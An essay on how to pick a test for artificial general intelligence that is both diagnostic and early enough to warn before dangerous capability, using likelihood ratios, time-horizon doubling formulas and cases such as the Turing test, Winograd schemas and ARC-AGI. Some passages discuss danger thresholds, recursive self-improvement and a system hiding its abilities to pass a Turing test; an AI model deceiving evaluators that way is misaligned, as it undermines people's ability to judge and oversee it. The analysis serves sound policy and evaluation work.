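# Capability thresholds for AGI: choosing a test between too easy and too late

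## What a test for general intelligence in machines is meant to do

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that can do most of the cognitive tasks people can do, though authors draw the line in different places. Several AI companies say they intend to build one, so someone will eventually need a test to judge whether a particular system qualifies. Choosing the test is hard because it can be too easy to pass or can identify AGI too late. IBM's chess computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, but it could do nothing except play chess, so its victory didn't show general intelligence. Hardly anyone would deny that a system that had automated every job people do was general, but if it could also do serious harm, it might do so before it had passed the test.

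### Narrow systems, general systems and the line between them

A narrow system can do only the kinds of task its makers built or trained it for. Helen Toner, who works on AI policy, gives the examples of programs that recognise zip codes or filter spam. *Artificial general intelligence*, a reference page from the engineers' professional body IEEE, describes a general system as one that can apply what it has learned in one setting to another without task-specific retraining.

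In *Do we already have AGI?*, Benjamin Todd distinguishes a system's generality, meaning how many tasks it can do, from how well it does each one. He considers Deep Blue narrow and strong, and GPT-2, an early language model, perhaps general and weak.

Sorting systems this way is no longer easy. Toner thinks the first ChatGPT, released in November 2022, was below human level in most ways but clearly general in a way that no AI before language models had been. Tools make sorting harder still. AI Snake Oil's *AGI is not a milestone* (2025) describes a hypothetical language model that is mediocre at chess but can search the web and run code. When given a chess game, it downloads a chess engine and plays at a superhuman level. A test designer has to decide beforehand whether that counts as the model's own ability, by fixing which tools the system may use.

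Researchers usually compare systems on a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. A score is evidence of intelligence only when paired with an operational definition, a procedure that stands in for a concept too vague to check directly. In the most famous one, which Alan Turing proposed in 1950, a judge exchanges text with an unseen person and an unseen machine, and the machine passes if the judge cannot reliably tell which is which. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (Aguilera Briones, 2026) describes this test as a substitute for the question of whether machines can think, which nobody could answer as it stood.

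A test for general intelligence is useful only to the extent that passing it is evidence of wider ability. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell makes this point about exams in Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?* (2024). Someone who passes the bar exam can probably do other things that lawyers do, but a machine with the same score may not be able to, because we infer wider ability from the score using what we know about people.

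Todd's two measures, the number of tasks an AI can do and how well it does them, both increase gradually. Any threshold for AGI is therefore a point someone chooses on a continuous scale, much as doctors choose the temperature that counts as a fever. Todd acknowledges that the choice is arbitrary but considers the human level a natural threshold. He argues that an AI with a narrower range than a person remains a tool, whereas one that can do almost everything a person can do could act independently and would be more like an addition to the workforce.

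*The Relativity of AGI* (2026) argues that "human-level" cannot define anything in theory, because people differ in education, culture and access to tools, and nobody has agreed on a list of tasks or a budget of resources for the comparison. That seems too strong for practical purposes, since a test designer can choose the people, tasks and resources. Researchers at Google DeepMind proposed in 2023 to call a general system "competent" when it reaches the level of the median skilled person and "expert" at the 90th percentile, which at least specifies the people to compare it with. They left open which tasks to use and how many, as Scientific American noted, so their scale is not yet a test. Aguilera Briones finds that the phrase "better than the average human at cognitive tasks" also fails to specify which humans, which tasks, and what conditions of access and effort.

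One way to compare very different tasks is by how long they take a skilled person. A system's time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds at a stated rate, usually 50%. A system with a 50% time horizon of two hours finishes about half of the tasks that take a skilled person two hours. The researcher Richard Ngo has made a related proposal for a series of thresholds based on working time. In AISafety.info's glossary, a "1-second AGI" can do most of what a person does in one second, such as recognising the objects in a picture, and a "1-month AGI" can develop new apps.

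### Where the term came from

The earliest reported use of "artificial general intelligence" seems to be in a paper about war, *Nanotechnology and International Security* (Gubrud, 1997). Gubrud used the term for systems that rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed, reason with general knowledge, and can replace a person in nearly any industrial or military operation. They did not have to be conscious. He worried about a war machine that could run without people, who can tire or refuse.

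Few people noticed Gubrud's paper, and the term spread from a different source, according to Ben Goertzel's *Who coined the term “AGI”?*. Around 2002, Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book on AI with broad abilities at the human level and beyond. Goertzel thought their working title, "Real AI", was too controversial, so he emailed friends for something better. Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, suggested "Artificial General Intelligence". The obvious alternative was "strong AI", but its opposite, "weak AI", seemed a disparaging name for systems like Deep Blue, and philosophers already used "strong AI" for a thesis about whether machines have minds. Goertzel learned of Gubrud's paper only some years later.

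According to Mitchell, the name caught on among researchers who felt that their field had shrunk to training computers for single tasks such as games. Joanna Bryson, who was working in AI at the time, remembers it as a pejorative that made everyone else's work look frivolous. She points out that some of those narrow projects, including game-playing, later helped the field advance.

The term AGI was first used mostly as a contrast with narrow AI, which was enough while every working system was narrow. Toner compares AGI to a cloud, which from far away looks like one thing in one direction. AI has since improved unevenly and is now far above human level at some tasks and below it at others, so a present-day system can meet one definition of AGI and fall well short of another. The debate is now about differences between definitions that nobody had needed to settle before. If AI had improved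 evenly, from preschooler to high schooler to PhD, a system would have met all the definitions at about the same time, and AGI might still look like one thing.

Interests also influence how AGI is defined. *AGI*, by METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, lists one definition based on $100 billion in profits, which is a reasonable concern for an investor but an odd measure of intelligence. Aguilera Briones argues that whoever sets the definition also determines when a company may say it has achieved AGI, which affects valuations and regulation. *Artificial Adaptive Intelligence* (2026) objects that AGI has had more definitions than any other concept in the field, and that too few of them have operational content.

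The choice of threshold strongly affects forecasts of when AGI will arrive. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report that language models drafted and human researchers checked and revised, discusses a large 2023 survey of AI researchers. The median forecast was 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour, a gap of 69 years between two targets that sound nearly alike. However, Sarma and colleagues also find that people who share a definition and look at the same data often still disagree about when AGI will come.

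### Recognising AGI, settling a forecast, giving a warning

People may want a test for AGI so that they can recognise AGI when it exists, settle a forecast about it, or get a warning while there is still time to act. They tend to speak as if one test would serve all three purposes.

Recognizing AGI requires a verdict that others will accept, and sometimes a contract depends on it. Scientific American's *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence* (2025) describes one such contract, which Microsoft and OpenAI revised in October 2025. Microsoft keeps special access to OpenAI's technology until OpenAI says it has reached AGI, and an expert panel must verify the claim. Observers' impressions are evidently not enough to settle the question, since Toner counts serious claims that AGI had arrived in April 2025, December 2025 and February 2026, while other people put it a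 decade or more away.

A judgment that a machine has general intelligence can be useful even if it comes late. The essay *AGI is Here* announces "minimum viable AGI", an AI just general enough to deserve the label, and concedes that the announcement perhaps should have come several models earlier. A historian would consider that delay minor. AI Snake Oil goes further, arguing that people can only call a system AGI in retrospect, because its effects depend on how they later use it.

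Forecasters need wording so exact that people who disagreed beforehand can agree afterwards on what happened. Metaculus, a website that collects and scores predictions, went to some lengths to provide it. The early version of Metaculus' *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised, tested, and publicly known of?* counts as AGI a single system that can do all of the following:

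- reliably pass a Turing test of the type that would win the Loebner Silver Prize, an award for chatbots;
- score 90% or more on a robust set of Winograd schemas, which are puzzles about what a pronoun refers to;
- reach the 75th percentile of students on the mathematics section of the SAT, the American college entrance exam, with fewer than ten SAT exams in its training data;
- explore all 24 rooms of the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* after less than 100 hours of play.

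The system must also be unified enough to explain, for example, its reasoning on an SAT problem. This requirement excludes a set of narrow programs packaged together. If people dispute the result, the question's author and two AI experts he chooses vote on it.

This test works fairly well for settling a forecast, because most of the items have a number attached and there is a rule for resolving disputes. It is close to useless as a warning, because nothing on the list is dangerous or has much to do with danger. A system that could plan and carry out a major cyberattack but kept getting stuck in the twentieth room of *Montezuma's Revenge* would leave the question open. The warning could also come late, because the rules date the event to the first public description of a qualifying system, and judges may not decide that it qualifies until later. This backdating doesn't hurt forecasters, but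 a government that had planned to act on the day of the pass would learn the date only after it had gone by.

The Metaculus question also does not work very well for recognizing general AI when it arrives. By October 2025 it had a more modest title, Anthony (2020), *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised, tested, and publicly announced?*, and Metaculus had a separate question for the first "general" system. Forecasters then expected the weakly general system in October 2027 and the general one in June 2033. In July 2026 Metaculus still included the weak version in its list of AGI questions, but the estimate had moved to August 2028. AI systems did not get worse in those nine months, so the later estimate probably has more to do with the question's detailed criteria, or with who was forecasting, than with the technology.

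A warning has to come early and concern something that calls for action. Sarma and colleagues suggest that governments set triggers for rethinking their plans, such as AI systems completing software projects of several weeks on their own, or AI substantially automating more than half of AI research. Neither would show that a system was generally intelligent. The research trigger would also be awkward as a forecasting question, because people could argue for months over what "substantially" means and AI companies are best placed to collect the figures, but it might still be a good warning. Even AI Snake Oil, which denies that AGI is a milestone of any kind, calls for early warning of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build more capable successors. The usual definitions of AGI would not provide that warning, since a system might meet them while being far from improving itself,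 or improve itself without meeting them.

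## The two demands on a test and how they conflict

A test that is meant to warn people about AGI has to do two things. A pass must be good evidence that the system is general, and it must come early enough for people to act on it. Harder tests seem to give better evidence, while easier tests seem to give earlier warning. The argument that no test may be able to do both has four premises and a conclusion:

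1. A useful test must be diagnostic, meaning that general systems are much more likely to pass it than narrow ones. (See "Tests that narrow systems can pass".)
2. A useful test must leave enough lead time. Lead time is the time between the first pass and the day a system reaches the danger threshold, the level of ability at which it could cause very serious harm if no new safeguards were in place. (See "Whether progress is gradual enough to leave a warning period".)
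3. Harder tests are more diagnostic. (See "Tests that narrow systems can pass".)
4. Harder tests leave less lead time. (See "Tests that may be passed only after the danger has begun" and "Whether dangerous abilities arrive together with general ability".)
5. Therefore, there may be no level of difficulty at which a test is both diagnostic enough and early enough. (For attempts to find one, see "Single tasks proposed as intermediate tests" and "Warning thresholds with a safety margin".)

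An intermediate test is hard enough to be diagnostic but easy enough to be passed before the danger threshold. Such a test may not exist, depending on how quickly evidence improves and warning time shrinks as tests get harder. If evidence improves quickly and warning time shrinks slowly, many tests would qualify.

A similar problem, now called the Collingridge dilemma, was described by David Collingridge in 1980. Early in a technology's life, people can still change its course but don't know enough about its harms to justify doing so. Genus and Stirling, in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, quote his account of what happens next: "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow". Critics of AGI tests describe the same trade-off between evidence and timing, but Collingridge worried that people would by then depend on the technology, whereas the danger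 of a late AGI test is that a system may already be able to do the harm. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law review article, argues that industrial countries have managed better than the dilemma would suggest. For example, they put millions of dirty cars on the road before regulating them, but regulation did catch up. The article adds that catching up counts as success only if nothing collapses or becomes irreversible in the meantime, and it includes "diffuse, expansive, and weakly defined technological capabilities" among the risks that are hardest to manage. Both caveats seem to apply to AGI. Collingridge himself thought the dilemma could be overcome, as *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* (2025) notes. He recommended keeping several technical options open and preferring technologies whose mistakes people can find quickly and correct cheaply.

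### How much a pass should change people's minds

The likelihood ratio is the usual measure of how diagnostic a test is. It is the chance that a general system passes divided by the chance that a narrow one does. If 80% of general systems pass and 40% of narrow ones do, the ratio is 2.

We can calculate how much a pass should change our estimate using Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence. Suppose we think a system has a 10% chance of being general before the test. Of 1,000 such systems, 100 would be general and 900 narrow. With the pass rates above, 80 general systems and 360 narrow ones would pass. Only 80 of those 440 are general, so a pass raises the probability from 10% to 18%. Now suppose a better test that only 4% of narrow systems pass, which has a ratio of 20. Then 80 general systems and 36 narrow ones would pass, and a pass would raise the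 probability to 69%.

If p is the probability before the test and R is the likelihood ratio, the general formula is:

Probability after a pass = pR / (pR + 1 − p)

Even with a ratio of 20, there is nearly a one in three chance that the system is narrow. The starting probability also matters a lot. A pass on the weaker test moves someone from 50% to 67%, which is about where a pass on the much better test leaves someone who started at 10%. Two people can therefore agree on how good a test is and still disagree about whether the system that passed it is general.

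The arithmetic also shows that premise 3, that harder tests are more diagnostic, holds only if the added difficulty lowers the pass rate of narrow systems by a larger proportion than that of general systems. Making a test harder usually lowers both rates. If a chess test requires beating a grandmaster instead of a beginner, almost every human fails and a chess program still passes, so the harder test is worse at telling general systems from narrow ones. Premise 3 is more plausible when the extra difficulty comes from longer or more varied work that the system's makers did not prepare it for.

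The meaning of a fail also matters, because people will be tempted to relax after one. Suppose 40% of general systems and 2% of narrow ones pass a very hard test. Its likelihood ratio is 20, so a pass is equally strong evidence on this test and on the one with pass rates of 80% and 4%. But 60 of the 100 general systems now fail, compared with 20 before. After a fail, the chance that the system is general is about 6% on the very hard test and 2% on the other one. Two tests with the same likelihood ratio can therefore give very different amounts of reassurance after a fail, and the harder one will usually give less.

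Several easy tests together might provide as much evidence as one hard test. Their likelihood ratios multiply if the tests are independent, meaning that among narrow systems (and among general ones) passing one test makes a system no more likely to pass another. Four independent tests with a ratio of 2 each have a combined ratio of 16, so passing all four would raise the probability that a system is general from 10% to 64%. Metaculus's four-part AGI question takes a similar approach. Real tests are rarely independent, though. A company that trains its model for one well-known test will probably train it for the others too, in which case the fourth pass adds much less evidence than the first.

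How much evidence is enough depends on what people will do with it. Suppose ignoring a real warning is four times as bad as responding to a false one. Responding makes sense once the probability that the warning is real exceeds 20%. Someone who starts at 10% needs evidence with a likelihood ratio of only 2.25 to reach that threshold, but a ratio of 81 to become 90% sure. Someone who wants to announce that AGI has arrived therefore needs a far more diagnostic test than someone deciding whether to draft an emergency plan.

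Two papers on AI governance favour acting on the weaker evidence. *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (2025) argues that policymakers may need to decide on incomplete information because the harms of delay often multiply, whereas the burdens of acting early, such as requiring additional guardrails after an interim safety test, often just add up. *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector* (2026) calls it an "evidence dilemma" that governments can't wait for definitive proof of every risk. It recommends that they act on the best evidence available, state what they are unsure of, and revise their controls as they learn more. Acting on weaker evidence would make premise 1 easier to satisfy, since a less diagnostic test could still be useful. But a few false alarms could lead people to ignore later alarms, so a false alarm may do more harm than the unnecessary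 response to it.

### How easy a test of general intelligence can be

Every general system would pass an ideal test, and every narrow system would fail it. Some people who debate definitions of AGI have looked for the easiest test that comes close, a test for "minimum viable AGI". A system that failed it would probably not be general, and if a system passed, even a sceptic would have to admit that it was general.

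One suggested test is whether the system could replace people in more than half of the jobs they can currently do. The reasoning is that an average person can do an average number of jobs after some training, so a general AI should be able to as well. The test would detect a superintelligent system but miss one that was only as general as a person, because nobody has ever been able to do more than half of all jobs, let alone do them better than the average worker in each.

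Defenders of the test reply that one person could learn many jobs. In an online discussion of the proposal, one defender was confident that they could do more than half of all jobs after perhaps three weeks of training, if they understood every human language, because many jobs, such as cashier or assembly-line worker, aren't very hard to learn. Another participant answered that this depends on how you count jobs. The claim is probably true if you weight each job by the number of people who do it, since a few common jobs employ so many workers. It is much less plausible if you count the entries in an official list of occupations, where surgeons might count as much as cashiers.

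The reply weakens the objection, but it also changes the test. A person who needs three weeks to learn a job can't do it today, so the claim is about how quickly people learn. An AI that had to perform half of all jobs without preparation would face a harder test than the person in the example. The test's designer would have to specify how much training the system may have, as well as how to count the jobs.

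Definitions that demand everything any human can do have a more severe version of the same problem. *If your AGI definition excludes most humans, it sucks* points out that such definitions sound like a normal human level but are far above it, because people's abilities vary so much. Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, question whether humans are truly general at all, and consider AGI a flawed concept even in its most coherent form. If they are right, improving the test would not help much, because there would be no clear property for it to detect. A government could still test for particular abilities it had reason to worry about.

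Passing a test can be strong evidence that a system is general, even if most people would fail that test. If 5% of general systems and 0.1% of narrow ones pass, a general system is 50 times as likely to pass, and a pass raises the probability that a system is general from 10% to about 85%. But 95% of general systems fail, so they could exist for a long time before one passed. The aim of a minimum test is therefore to detect general systems earlier without passing narrow ones. The people who posed the question never agreed on the minimum a general system must be able to do, or on how much a system could do and still count as narrow.

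### How much warning a test gives

To calculate lead time, we need to put the difficulty of the test and the level of danger on the same scale, and working time is a convenient one. Ngo's *Clarifying and predicting AGI* uses it to measure general ability. A system is a "t-AGI", such as a "1-second AGI" or a "1-month AGI", if it beats most human experts who have time t on most cognitive tasks. Time horizon is a less demanding measure, because a system only needs to succeed at about half of the tasks of a given length.

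Suppose that the time horizon of the best AI systems doubles every d months. Someone sets a test at a horizon of H_T hours, and systems become dangerous at a horizon of H_D hours. After the first pass, the horizon has to grow from H_T to H_D. The number of doublings this takes is the power to which 2 must be raised to give H_D/H_T, which is written log2(H_D/H_T). Each doubling takes d months, so:

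Lead time = d × log2(H_D/H_T)

For example, if the test is set at a horizon of 20 hours and the danger begins at 160 hours, the horizon has to double three times to get from one to the other. If it doubles every four months, there is a year of warning.

This lead time must cover the time people need to prepare and also the gap between tests. A system that reaches the required level the day after a test will go unnoticed until the next one, so in the worst case the whole gap is lost. Gaps are a practical problem, since METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a web page that tracks measurements of new systems, warns that results may come some time after a model's release and that METR may skip some releases entirely. If P is the preparation time and G is the gap, both in months, the condition is:

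d × log2(H_D/H_T) ≥ P + G

Solving for H_T gives the hardest test that still leaves enough time:

H_T ≤ H_D / 2^((P + G)/d)

The numbers in this example are invented to show how the condition works. Suppose danger begins at a horizon of 160 hours, or four weeks of full-time work, and a government needs nine months to prepare and tests the best systems every three months. The lead time must then be at least 12 months. Suppose also that only tests of 24 hours or more are diagnostic, because narrow systems can pass shorter ones. The table shows the result for three doubling times. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives a doubling time of seven months for the whole series of models since GPT-2, while *METR time horizons now 10x/year* describes a faster trend from 2024 on.

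| Doubling time | Doublings in 12 months | Hardest test that gives 12 months' warning | Tests that are also diagnostic | Warning from a 24-hour test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 1.7 | about 49 hours | 24 to 49 hours | 19 months |
| 4 months | 3 | 20 hours | none | 11 months |
| 89 days | 4.1 | about 9 hours | none | 8 months |

With a doubling time of seven months, any test between 24 and 49 hours long would work. With the two faster doubling times, every test long enough to be diagnostic comes too late. No length is suitable once the doubling time drops below about 4.4 months, so on these assumptions the dilemma arises at only some plausible speeds of progress.

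The doubling time matters so much because it is in the exponent. If danger began at 320 hours instead of 160, the hardest permitted test would double in length in every row, to about 98, 40 and 19 hours. That would make room for a diagnostic test in the four-month case but not in the 89-day case. Halving the time needed from 12 months to six would make room in all three cases, with the hardest permitted tests at about 88, 57 and 39 hours.

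Testing more often could save a government at most three of the 12 months in this example. It would have to do most of its other preparation, such as drafting laws or building secure facilities, before any system passed. Much of this work would be cheap compared with halting a company's work, so the government could reasonably begin it on weaker evidence, such as a pass on an easier test.

### What the calculation leaves out

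Measurement error alone could close the range of usable test lengths, even in the most favourable row of the table. In *Thomas Kwa's Shortform*, Kwa, a main author of METR's original paper on time horizons, estimates that the historical error is about a factor of two in each direction, and he considers it worse for recent models. If a system's true horizon is twice the measured one, the system passes the test one doubling late. With a doubling time of seven months, a planned 12-month warning shrinks to five. A cautious designer could allow for this by halving the length of the test, but the upper limit would then fall from about 49 hours to just over 24, barely above the 24-hour minimum.

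The formula also assumes a constant doubling time. If progress speeds up after a model passes the test, perhaps because AI systems have become good enough to help develop their successors, the real warning will be shorter than the calculated one. If progress slows, it will be longer. The formula doesn't account for sudden jumps either. If one model has a horizon of 20 hours and the next has a horizon of 200, the second model would pass a 49-hour test and cross the 160-hour danger threshold at the same time, so the test would give no warning.

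Using one number for danger is also a simplification, because a horizon is an average over a particular set of tasks and a system can be much better at some kinds of work than at others. It might be able to do a month's worth of hacking while its average horizon is still a day. Danger could also begin well before the system succeeds half the time at the relevant tasks, since an attacker who can try a hundred times may need only one success.

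A time horizon measures how long tasks would take a person, and Kwa stresses that it is not the length of time an AI can work independently. AI systems are usually much faster than people when they succeed. A system with a horizon of 160 hours would probably not take four weeks to do something harmful, so people shouldn't count the 160 hours as extra time in which to catch it.

Building the test also takes time. METR's *February 2026 Progress Report* (2026) describes even its expanded set of tasks as nearly saturated (the best systems already solve almost all of it) and says METR needs to design longer tasks to measure stronger systems. A 49-hour limit is of little use if nobody has enough tasks of that length. Long tasks are slow to prepare because skilled people have to do them to establish how long they take. If the tasks aren't ready when systems become good enough to pass, the delay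 shortens the lead time, just as a gap between tests does.

The 24-hour minimum is the least realistic part of the example. The likelihood ratio doesn't change abruptly at 24 hours, so a 20-hour test would presumably be only slightly less diagnostic. In the four-month case, a government might sensibly accept that test and its somewhat weaker evidence instead of giving up on a warning. An empty range in the table therefore means that the government would have to compromise on evidence or on time, not that every test would be useless. The compromise is much worse in the 89-day case, where the test could be only about nine hours long, less than half the minimum.

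### Choosing an event to forecast

The formula needs dates for the test and the danger, so forecasters have to decide which events those dates refer to. *If you're forecasting AI progress or asking someone about their timelines*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, recommends choosing an event that tracks something people care about and is easy to forecast. It may also help if the event is simple or concrete, and if it depends only on what the AI can do.

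The popular choices do badly on these criteria. "AGI" is vague, and the post argues that people care about how capable a system is, not directly about how general it is. "Transformative AI" originally meant AI that brings about a change comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution, but whether AI does this also depends on the rest of the world. The post gives a hypothetical example in which the AI of 2025 would take ten years to bring about such a change if progress stopped, and the AI of 2026 would take one. The 2026 system would then bring about the change, so a forecaster waiting for transformative AI would miss that the 2025 system was already capable of it.

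Other events are clearer but come too late. "High-level machine intelligence" means that unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. According to the post, this will probably happen after the events people should be watching for, so premise 4, that harder tests leave less lead time, applies to forecasts too. One could instead forecast the "point of no return", when people trying to reduce the risks from AI lose the ability to do much about them. That is close to what we want to know, but people may lose this ability gradually, and forecasting it would require forecasting narrower events first.

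The post therefore leans towards forecasting specific capabilities. It quotes the researcher Michael Aird, who thinks it may be more useful to know when AI will reach various earlier levels, in what order and how far apart, than to know when transformative AI will arrive. Calculating lead time requires the same information. If danger comes 18 months after a system passes the test, people who need 12 months to prepare have enough time whether the pass comes in 2027 or 2035. They could not learn the length of that gap from a forecast of the date of AGI, however accurate.

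A more specific event is the arrival of an "Automated Coder", which the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) defines as an AI so useful that the leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. This is narrower than AGI but still important, since a company that can automate its programming may make faster progress on AI. Forecasters can also connect it to measurements. The model behind the update originally used METR's coding time horizons to estimate how much computing power an Automated Coder would require. But no company is likely to have to choose between its engineers and AI, so someone would have to judge which it would have chosen. The answer could also depend on wages and the price of computing, so the event could arrive sooner or later without any change in what the AI can do.

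Even a question about a well-chosen event can be misunderstood. The post recommends that surveys sometimes specify whether a question is about when something will happen or when it will become feasible. The difference can greatly affect estimates of lead time. A system reaches the danger threshold once it could carry out a serious attack, even if nobody uses it for one until a year later. In that case, a forecast of the first attack would overstate the warning period by a year.

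## Tests that narrow systems can pass

Narrow systems have repeatedly done tasks that people had said would require general intelligence. Chess is the best-known example. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who has long warned about the risks of advanced AI, argued in 2017 that we should expect this, because the first impressive things AI does are usually easier than they looked.

### Why the first impressive results mislead

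Until a machine has done a task, nobody knows how much intelligence the task requires or how easily a program could get around that requirement. Experts therefore overestimate the difficulty of some tasks and underestimate others. As AI improves, the first tasks it manages will tend to be the ones that experts overestimated most. Yudkowsky gives the example of a program that does something impressive in 1974. AI wasn't very advanced then, so the task probably had a simple solution that nobody had noticed.

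Suppose experts list ten tasks that they think only a general system could do. They are right about eight, but a narrow system could do the other two by using shortcuts. A task picked at random from the list has a 20% chance of having a shortcut. But the first task that AI does will almost certainly be one of those two, assuming shortcuts are easier to find than general intelligence is to build. Auctions have a similar problem, called the winner's curse, because the highest bidder is often the person who most overestimated the item's value.

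AI enthusiasts have long complained that as soon as a machine can do something, people stop calling it intelligence. Yudkowsky thinks this complaint misses the selection effect. If a task turns out to have a shortcut, it is reasonable to think less of it as a test of intelligence. But someone could claim there was a shortcut after every pass, even one by a system that really was general. To know whether the claim is right, we have to look at how the system did the task.

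Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, which some people had expected would require a program much closer to AGI. Its special hardware examined about 200 million positions a second, and it judged them by rules its engineers had tuned for chess. Hardly any of this was useful for other problems, so its win showed that a machine could play excellent chess without techniques that generalise.

DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, years earlier than many people had expected. Some had considered Go one of the last things AI would master before AGI. Go has too many possible moves for Deep Blue's approach to work well, so AlphaGo used neural networks that learned from human games and from playing against itself. Yudkowsky thought the win showed less about how easy Go was than about how much fairly general learning methods could achieve. That seems right, since DeepMind later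 used a similar method to build AlphaZero, which learned chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi. But AlphaGo itself could only play Go. The results of the two matches alone could not have shown that AlphaGo's methods were much more promising than Deep Blue's.

Even this reading is uncertain. Yudkowsky points out that if we could watch a thousand Earths, we might learn whether a computer Go champion reliably comes ten years before AGI. We have only one, so anyone can still argue that Go was just easier than expected.

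One partial remedy is to list varied tasks in advance and wait for AI to do all or nearly all of them before drawing any conclusion. The first few successes would then matter much less. However, the selection effect also works in the other direction, because the last tasks left will tend to be those whose difficulty people underestimated. A general system might therefore exist for some time before it finished the list.

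### The Turing test

How hard it is to pass a Turing test with a shortcut depends a lot on the judges and the rules. Turing's original version seems hard to pass that way because a judge can ask about anything. The Loebner Prize, an annual contest for chatbots, first put a version of the test into practice in 1991. *Lessons from a Restricted Turing Test*, by the computer scientist Stuart Shieber, describes how ten judges conversed with ten contestants, six of which were programs. The organisers found the judges through a newspaper advertisement and chose people with no special expertise in computer science. They realised that no program had any chance of passing Turing's original test, so they changed the structure and the scoring, and limited each conversation to a single topic. These changes improved the contest but made a pass much weaker evidence of intelligence.

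Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen ran a more careful trial in 2025. Each participant had two five-minute text conversations at the same time, one with a person and one with an AI system, then said which was the person. When the researchers told OpenAI's GPT-4.5 to adopt a particular persona, participants picked it as the human 73% of the time. Random guessing would have given about 50%, so participants found GPT-4.5 more convincing than the real people. Meta's LLaMa-3.1, with the same instructions, reached 56%.

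Participants in the trial chose ELIZA, a 1960s program that does little more than turn the user's own statements into questions, as the human 23% of the time. GPT-4o, which had no instructions to adopt a persona, did slightly worse at 21%, even though it could write software and translate between dozens of languages. A five-minute conversation with an ordinary person seems to measure how human a system appears, which is only loosely related to how many things it can do.

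A Turing test with longer conversations and expert judges would be harder to pass. *On the Loebner Silver Prize (a Turing test)*, a 2023 post, argues that the Turing test is the hardest of the four parts of Metaculus's question about "weakly general AI" because it is the only one in which someone is trying to make the system fail. A judge could, for example, propose a board game and play it over text. A commenter on *Is weakly general AI already possible* noted that GPT-4 was bad at most board games. In October 2025, the median forecast on Metaculus's *When will an AI first pass a long, informed, adversarial Turing test* (2022) was May 2029, more than four years after GPT-4.5 did so well in the five-minute version.

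But a stricter Turing test could also fail a general system for reasons that have little to do with intelligence. A judge could ask the system for something its developer forbids, such as help with a crime, and recognise it by its standard refusal. The system would also have to hide how much it knows and how fast it can type, so a very capable one that made no effort to deceive anyone would fail at once.

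### Winograd schemas

Winograd schemas were supposed to be harder to fake than conversation. A typical one reads "The trophy does not fit in the suitcase because it is too big", and the system has to say whether "it" means the trophy or the suitcase. Changing "big" to "small" changes the answer. People find this easy because they know how objects fit inside one another. A program that knows only which words tend to occur together should do no better than guessing, which gets half the answers right.

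Around 2017, the best programs scored between 50% and 60%. One researcher was quite confident that no technique would get them to 80% or 90% within two years. A few months later, a new method reached about 70%, and by 2019 language models scored around 90% on versions of the challenge.

Keisuke Sakaguchi and colleagues suspected that the models were exploiting clues in the wording. For example, in "The lions ate the zebras because they are predators", a program can correctly pick the lions as "they" just because "predators" often appears near "lions". In 2019, they published WinoGrande, a larger set of puzzles, and used an algorithm to filter out questions with such clues. The best systems at the time scored between 59% and 79% on it, while people scored 94%. The puzzles in both sets looked much the same to a human reader, so shortcuts probably accounted for a good part of the 90%.

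### ARC-AGI and the dispute over GPT-6 Astra

François Chollet, a French computer scientist, released the first version of the ARC-AGI test in 2019. Science News' *As AI advances, the meaning of artificial general intelligence remains murky* explains that each task has several examples of one pattern of coloured squares turning into another, and the system has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. Chollet wanted to exclude the kind of help that chess programs had received from decades of human knowledge about chess. *ARC-AGI*, a page from ARC Prize, the foundation that now runs the test, argues that when a system has specialised knowledge that people lack, its score measures how clever its developers were. The tasks therefore use only basic concepts that everyone shares. They are meant to be easy for people, even children, and hard for AI.

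OpenAI's o3 model did far better on the first version of ARC than any earlier model, and some researchers considered this a breakthrough. But the computer scientist Ben Recht told Science News, "There's nothing about ARC that's general. It's so specific and weird." José Hernández-Orallo, who studies how to evaluate AI, suggested that the test may mostly measure how well a model recognises images, since earlier language models could solve similar problems when someone described the grids in words.

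A program with enough computing power could also solve some tasks by search. The number of possible grids is limited, so it can generate many answers and choose the one that fits best. Chollet has said that about half of the original tasks were vulnerable to this. The o3 model was expensive to run, at about $30 per task in its efficient mode and about $3,000 in its less efficient one. Expense is now a weaker objection, because ARC Prize has since verified a score of 98% for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro at $0.52 per task.

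ARC Prize released a harder version, ARC-AGI-2, in 2025, and o3 scored about 3% on it. The post *OpenAI's o3 model scores 3% on the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark* called this clear evidence that the best models were far below human-level general intelligence, but said that a human-level score would not be evidence of general intelligence. Both claims can be true. Suppose a system has a 10% chance of being general, and 99% of general systems and 40% of narrow ones pass an easy puzzle test. Passing would raise that chance to only 22%, but failing would reduce it to about 0.2%.

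ARC-AGI-2's designers choose tasks that current AI does badly on. The best models are therefore bound to score low at release, and their low scores are much less informative than if the designers had picked tasks without checking how the models performed on them. The scores have since risen, and forecasters on Metaculus expect the highest score before 2027 to be 96.5%.

The third version is less like an exam. It puts the system into small game-like environments without instructions, so the system has to discover the rules and the goal by trying things out. People can solve all of the environments. According to the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the best frontier model scored 0.50% at the launch in March 2026. On 3 September, OpenAI's new model, GPT-6 Astra, got two very different scores:

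| ARC-AGI-3 result | Score |
|---|---|
| Best frontier model at the March 2026 launch | 0.50% |
| GPT-6 Astra on ARC Prize's Standard harness | 62.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra on ARC Prize's Provider Adapter harness | 99.9% |

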